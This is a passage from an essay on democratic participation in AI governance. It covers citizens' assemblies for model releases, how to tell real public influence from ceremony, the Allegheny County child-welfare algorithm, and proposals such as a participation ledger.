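Citizens' assemblies usually take months, while developers decide on releases in weeks. This difference need not rule assemblies out if the members have already been briefed and have agreed on limits. It remains a serious problem if nobody foresaw the danger, because the members would have to learn about it and form a view in a few days. For emergencies, the Forum essay proposes that an assembly set the bounds of permissible action in advance, so that officials can act fast within them.

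Having a model simulate the panel's answers would be even quicker. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace genuine participation in this way. A simulation might help organisers draft better questions. But fairness gives people who bear a risk a claim to be heard, and predicting what they would say doesn't satisfy that claim.

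Secrecy is harder to deal with. A full account of how Astra found and exploited flaws would help criminals, and 100 people are unlikely to keep it secret. The best reply is that most members don't need the full account to judge whether a risk is worth taking. They need to know what an attack could do and how often the safeguards fail, but not the code. A few members could obtain security clearance, read the confidential annex and report whether the public summary was fair.

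British courts use a similar method in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. A known flaw is that the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence. Cleared members of a panel would face the same restriction with their uncleared colleagues. It would help if the testers, not the company, decided what to withhold, since a company may be tempted to call information dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

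Few people chosen by lot would understand a cyber evaluation, but they wouldn't have to conduct one, and ordinary people have given usable advice on technical subjects before. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a digital services regulator and more transparency about decisions made by algorithms. The Forum essay cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into specific policies while considering who should bear the burden.

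Members might also defer to the most persuasive expert, as could happen on the panels that Frazier and Reddie propose. Organisers can invite experts who disagree and let members call their own. Taiwan's rule of persuading nine other people also gives sceptics at each table some power. These measures don't help much if every available expert has worked for the industry.

### Organisation, rivals and money

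Everyone has a stake in AI, so no single group can speak for the people affected in the way a charity can speak for patients with one disease. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* complains that one side, not the public, has turned up organised at every stage of recent AI legislation in London, Brussels and Washington. For the meeting itself, random selection is a good answer to this, because nobody has to organise to be picked.

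Organisation also matters after the decision, because someone has to notice and object if a company quietly drops a condition. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary assemblies and should pay more attention to enduring publics. A panel would probably achieve more if unions, hospital associations and consumer groups followed its work and could hold companies to what they told the panel.

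The AIDS activists could disrupt trials, and workers can strike, but such groups may not always have much leverage. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses a warning by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do people's work. This prediction is speculative, but if it is right, rights over releases would be easier to win now than after it comes true.

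The concern that public input could help a rival applies to some designs more than others. The imagined panel runs alongside testing that OpenAI was doing anyway, so only a recommendation to wait would delay the release. How much a delay matters depends on how close the rival is and whether its model is equally dangerous. A panel can't establish either, but it can ask the developer to name the rival and estimate the gap, which is better than accepting a general appeal to competition.

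Developers might also move their business to countries with weaker rules. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) lists this among the obstacles to democratic control of AI, along with market and geopolitical incentives. A government can reduce the problem by applying the same notice period to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, much as a foreign drug company needs FDA approval to sell in the United States. This would not stop a foreign developer from building a dangerous model and using it at home, and a panel on releases offers little protection against that danger.

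AI companies have the money to pay for this, but if OpenAI hired the organisers, it could choose people who asked gentle questions. Charging fees as the FDA does would partly solve this problem. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviewing their applications since 1992, but a company can't choose its reviewers or get its money back if its drug isn't approved. AI developers could similarly pay a levy, fixed by law for several years, to an independent secretariat. Critics of the FDA's fees say they have made the agency too attentive to the industry's deadlines, and a levy might put the same pressure on the secretariat. Funding it from general taxes would avoid that, but a hostile government could then cut the panel's funding.

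### Panels and parliaments

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies the power to make decisions. She argues that elected legislatures have a better claim than an assembly chosen by lottery to decide what risks a country should run. Supporters say that an assembly resembles the population, so it reaches the conclusions that everyone would reach with the same time and information. Lafont answers that members stop resembling the population as they learn, and after three months of briefings they may hold views that most people reject.

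Everyone else would then have to defer blindly to members they didn't elect and can't vote out, without having heard the arguments that changed the members' minds. Lafont thinks this bypasses the real work of democracy, which is to persuade the people who must live with a decision. She would still keep assemblies, which can draw attention to a neglected problem or contest an official decision, as long as the rest of the public can weigh their reasons and disagree.

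Pointing out that voters also defer to legislators only partly answers Lafont, because voters can remove legislators at the next election. The better reply is that no legislature currently decides whether to release a model, so a panel on Astra would have taken influence from OpenAI's leadership, not from Congress. Landemore (2026), in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, argues for participation on the grounds that elected officials, experts and companies should not settle AI's purpose and limits on their own. That position still leaves legislatures a large role.

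A panel could also help legislators. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent but that few agree on whom to trust with it. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang by noting that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. A panel could show which trade-offs people accept after hearing the arguments, and others could read its published reasons and decide whether they agree.

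Lafont's critique is strongest against a panel with a veto, and against any global assembly whose decisions were final, since no world legislature could overrule it. The critique is much weaker against a panel that a legislature creates, if the developer must respond publicly to the panel's recommendations but may reject them. A company could still release a model that 90 of the 100 members wanted to delay. If voters thought that was wrong, they could press their representatives to give the regulator the power to block such releases.

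## Telling real influence from ceremony

To tell whether people's input could have changed a decision, an inspector has to look at when they took part, what they had the power to stop, and what happened to the points the organisation rejected. Attendance figures and quotes from satisfied participants don't show this, and an organisation can use them to make almost any consultation look successful.

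### Six questions for an inspector

1. Did people take part while the decision was still open?
2. Could "no" have been an answer?
3. Did participants see the evidence?
4. Did the organisation publish its reasons for what it refused?
5. Can an outsider trace a change to an input?
6. Could anyone appeal?

The inspector can usually answer the first question by comparing the date participants first spoke with the dates of contracts, budgets and announcements. If the organisation had already signed a contract to build a system, participants might still have affected its details, but probably not the decision to build it.

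For the second question, she asks who could have stopped the project and what they would have had to hear to do so. A consultation on details can be honest. A city that has openly voted to build a clinic may reasonably ask residents only where to put it, as long as it doesn't later cite their answers as support for building it.

She then compares the documents that decision-makers used with those that participants received, and checks whether participants had time to read theirs. If some evidence had to stay secret, she finds out who chose what to withhold.

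The fourth question is about refused input, because organisations readily publicise the suggestions they accept. The inspector can draw ten submissions at random and look for a reply to each. If a fifth of all submissions got no reply, her sample would include at least one unanswered submission about 89 per cent of the time.

To trace whether a consultation changed a decision, an assessor needs a draft from before it began. Otherwise the organisation may credit participants with something it had already planned. Even when a change matches what participants asked for, someone else may have prompted it. For example, manufacturers had also raised most of the themes in patients' submissions to NICE. The assessor also checks who may bring an appeal, who hears it and what that body can do.

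She shouldn't add up the answers, because if nothing participants said could have changed the outcome, the input was ceremonial, however well it was documented. Failing to find a change is weaker evidence of ceremony, since there may have been good reasons not to make one.

The inspector may have little evidence beyond the organiser's own account. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 AI projects with documented public participation and found persistent gaps in corroboration from other sources.

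### Allegheny County's child-welfare algorithm

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using an algorithm to help its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each child from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years because of serious safety problems. It draws on county records that include publicly funded mental health care, drug treatment and jail bookings.

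Allegheny County seemed to do everything an adviser might recommend. It ran an open competition for the contract, held community meetings, commissioned an ethics review and hired two outside teams to evaluate the results. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined what became of the public's input by reading 22 documents on three American public-sector systems, including eight about Allegheny's. They noted who spoke in each document, how officials described the input and what was missing.

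They found that no official document recorded the basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Families whose data the tool uses did not appear in the documents as participants either. The recorded public discussion was about matters such as whether the tool would collect new data.

The missing objection was serious. Eubanks (2018), who wrote a book on automated systems and the poor, pointed out that the county has data on families who use public services but not on those who pay for help privately. A mother who gets drug treatment through a public programme leaves a record that a richer mother who pays for private treatment doesn't. Eubanks quotes a county official, Erin Dalton, as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children.

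Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem a "legibility trap". An agency has to document participation to get credit for it, and it chooses in advance which categories to record, such as attendance or comments on privacy. An objection to the whole project fits none of these categories, so it is left out of the record even if the staff are sincere.

The county's documents describe the consultation more fully than the study does. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes three early meetings with outside stakeholders and funders, followed by three open meetings to which the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Pandey and Saxena quote this passage but stop before the open meetings. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018),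 one of the two outside evaluations, also lists "consumer groups" among those attending, and Pandey and Saxena leave them out. These groups may have included people who had used the county's services.

The county also defended the tool on its merits, arguing in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) that the fair comparison was with existing practice. It said that staff could already see the same data and that their decisions were open to error and racial bias. According to an older page on the county's website, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff dismissed 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones before the tool was introduced. Supervisors can overrule the score, and when using the first version, they declined to investigate more than a third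 of the children it rated most at risk.

The second outside evaluation, from Stanford University, found that staff identified more children who needed help without a significant rise in investigations. The gap between the rates at which the county opened cases for black and white children also narrowed. Pandey and Saxena cite separate research suggesting that staff deserve much of the credit for smaller disparities. It found a 20 per cent racial disparity in the algorithm's recommendations on whom to investigate, which staff cut to 9 per cent by using their judgement.

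On poverty, the county replied that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score. Eubanks took this to mean that benefits raised the score for the other 55 per cent, but they may have had no effect for some of those families. Either way, the reply is about how the model works, and someone could accept every figure in it and still think it unfair to watch poor families more closely than rich ones.

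The county published rebuttals to Eubanks in January 2018 and to the Associated Press in May 2022. Neither is among Pandey and Saxena's 22 documents, so their finding applies to the official record of how the county developed and evaluated the tool, not to everything it published. But the first rebuttal came 17 months after the tool went into use, and the county addressed it to Eubanks, a book author, rather than to families at a meeting.

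The six questions show where the process failed:

- **Timing.** The county asked for bids on predictive tools in 2014. Hornby Zeller Associates describe the later meetings as informing people about "the County's decision". Some large choices were open early on, since Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, report that the county chose to score families when someone called the hotline, rather than at a child's birth. They put this down to "discussion and preliminary work", without naming who asked for it.
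- **Saying no.** Pandey and Saxena conclude that the community had no standing, because the researchers who built the tool answered only to the county.
- **Evidence.** The county published the list of variables. When Eubanks asked how much weight each one carried, the county and its contractors refused to tell her.
- **Reasons and changes.** The county states that feedback from the meetings "influenced the project throughout its development" but gives no example. By contrast, it credits the outside evaluations with improvements in the second version, so it could trace a change when the input came from professionals.
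- **Appeal.** Only hotline staff and their supervisors see the score. A summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds the ACLU, of an analysis that the ACLU later helped write reports "no mechanism to amend past data".

Pandey and Saxena rely on documents, so they can't establish what people said at the meetings or what officials thought about it. They take the poverty objection from a 2019 study of affected families that two of the tool's designers co-wrote, so the designers had heard it by then. The county has not publicly answered the people who raised it.

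They contrast Allegheny with Oakland, California, where the council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. They credit four conditions:

- The law provided for a binding "no" before any particular consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology.
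- The review continued every year.

The commission only advises, so only the council can issue a binding refusal. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff, which made their right to see the evidence harder to use. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

### Five schemes under the same questions

The table applies the test to five schemes from health and AI. The marks are judgements, and a reader might reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

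| Question | NICE appraisal | FDA preference study | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | EU code process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the decision open? | Yes: patient groups comment from the scope onwards | Yes: the survey comes before the FDA's decision | Yes: participants voted before training | Partly: OpenAI already had plans for one disputed topic | Yes: participants commented on three drafts |
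| Could "no" be an answer? | Yes: NICE can refuse a drug | Partly: many surveys offer "no treatment", but not all | Partly: people could reject a statement, but not the model | Partly: people could rank an answer last, but not reject a rule | Partly: people could oppose a measure, but only developers could refuse to sign |
| Did participants see the evidence? | Partly: documents contain redactions | No: respondents see described options, not the application | No: people saw statements, not test results | No: people did not read the Model Spec | Partly: people saw the drafts, but missed the developers' workshops |
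| Were there reasons for refusals? | Partly: guidance explains the decision, but not every omitted point | No: respondents get no reply | Partly: the cut-off was public, but moderators judged relevance | Yes: OpenAI explained what it refused or deferred | Partly: the chairs explained drafts in general, not comment by comment |
| Can a change be traced? | Partly: guidance credits patients, but others often made the same point | Partly: clear for the ear-tube trial, unclear for the Maestro | Yes: statements became training instructions | Partly: wording changed, but nobody checked it with participants | Partly: fundamental rights returned after complaints, perhaps for other reasons |
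| Could anyone appeal? | Yes: patient groups that took part, on narrow grounds | No: answering a survey gives no right to appeal | No: Anthropic offered no route | No: OpenAI's staff had the last word | No: commenting gave no right to contest the text |

The FDA column looks worse than it is, because a preference study is meant to collect evidence, not to give its respondents standing.

Collective Constitutional AI makes changes easier to trace than NICE does because it used a published formula to choose statements. But the changes can be traced only as far as the training instructions, since nobody measured whether the model followed them.

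### A ledger of public input

Most of these organisations could make changes easier to trace by keeping better records. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a database that links what people contributed to what the organisation changed and to a test of whether the change worked.

Mushkani's example is a public consultation that uses AI to generate pictures of new urban spaces. Participants notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records their complaint with its date and context, their role, what they consented to and how much the organisers paid them. The system's maintainers record any correction as a change and must cite the complaint that prompted it.

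The maintainers also turn the complaint into a test, with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide, that they can run before and after the correction. Others can then use the test to check whether a general promise about accessibility has been kept. The maintainers rerun it on every later version because an update may bring the old fault back.

If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to ask the organisation to pause that function until it passes. The ledger can also record a credit when a test from the public catches a fault, so that the organisation can pay the people who contributed the test.

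A voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, through a contract or its own release controls. A city could stop its planners from using the faulty image generator, but it couldn't make the developer withdraw the tool from other customers. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is not a legal instrument. For a frontier model, the developer would have to agree to honour vouchers, or a government would have to require it to.

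Nobody has yet reported using the ledger in practice. Mushkani tested the need for it by reviewing documents from four urban AI projects that had involved the public. None of the projects fully documented the links between contributions and changes, and only one specified how it paid participants.

Mushkani warns that a ledger could also become "performative compliance", in which an organisation fills in every field and keeps all the power. The links record only what maintainers claim. Mushkani's design can reveal whether someone rewrote an entry later, but not whether a developer credited the public with a change it was going to make anyway. A company could also log only the easy complaints.

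Pandey and Saxena expect more detailed records to filter out the same objections as before, because the categories do not change. A complaint about wheelchair paths is easy to turn into a test. "Do not score families for being poor" might become a rule about which data the tool can use, but "do not build this" leads to no change in the system, so its entry in the ledger could have no links.

Requiring an organisation to give a written reason whenever a contribution leads to no change could address part of this problem. An outside inspector could then check a sample of the refusals. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system. The organisation would also have to protect people's identities, since a detailed record of who objected could help it punish them.

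### Participation as a design fix

Some critics think better procedures don't address the main problem. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that inviting people into the design process doesn't by itself change who owns a system or profits from it. Much of what developers call participation is unpaid work, such as labelling images or correcting a model's mistakes. Consultation can also make a company appear to have public consent, which they call "participation-washing". They want developers to recognise participation as work, adapt it to its setting, plan for the long term and learn from failures.

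Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, which found that most projects only consulted people. They add that being repeatedly ignored is itself a harm. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". The police there had signed a contract in 2017 without public input or the council's approval.

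Participation can bring in useful facts even when participants have no vote. Denver residents explained why their neighbours needed the local shops, and patients told NICE that they skipped insulin, though neither group had a vote. If a developer had to share power before consulting anyone, it would probably consult fewer people and miss more faults.

Weak participation can also help people demand something stronger. Detroit's campaigners lost a council vote on the facial-recognition contract in September 2020. The following year the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. Petty objected that the ordinance let the police define the emergencies in which they could bypass it. That is a real weakness, but the campaigners still gained a legal right they had not had in 2017.

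This reply has limits, because the campaigners in Detroit and Oakland got their laws by organising outside the official process. A hearing may have given them publicity and practice, but not the power to make a council act. A company can also use a weak scheme to argue that it has already consulted the public and needs no regulator.

A weak scheme is more likely to help people get a stronger one if it gives them information they can use. Allegheny County gave Eubanks interviews and published its list of variables, and she used both to make a more precise criticism and to ask for the weights. A company that publishes its evidence and its refusals gives its critics similar material, even if it rejects everything they ask for. If it publishes only the number of people who took part, the next group has to start again.
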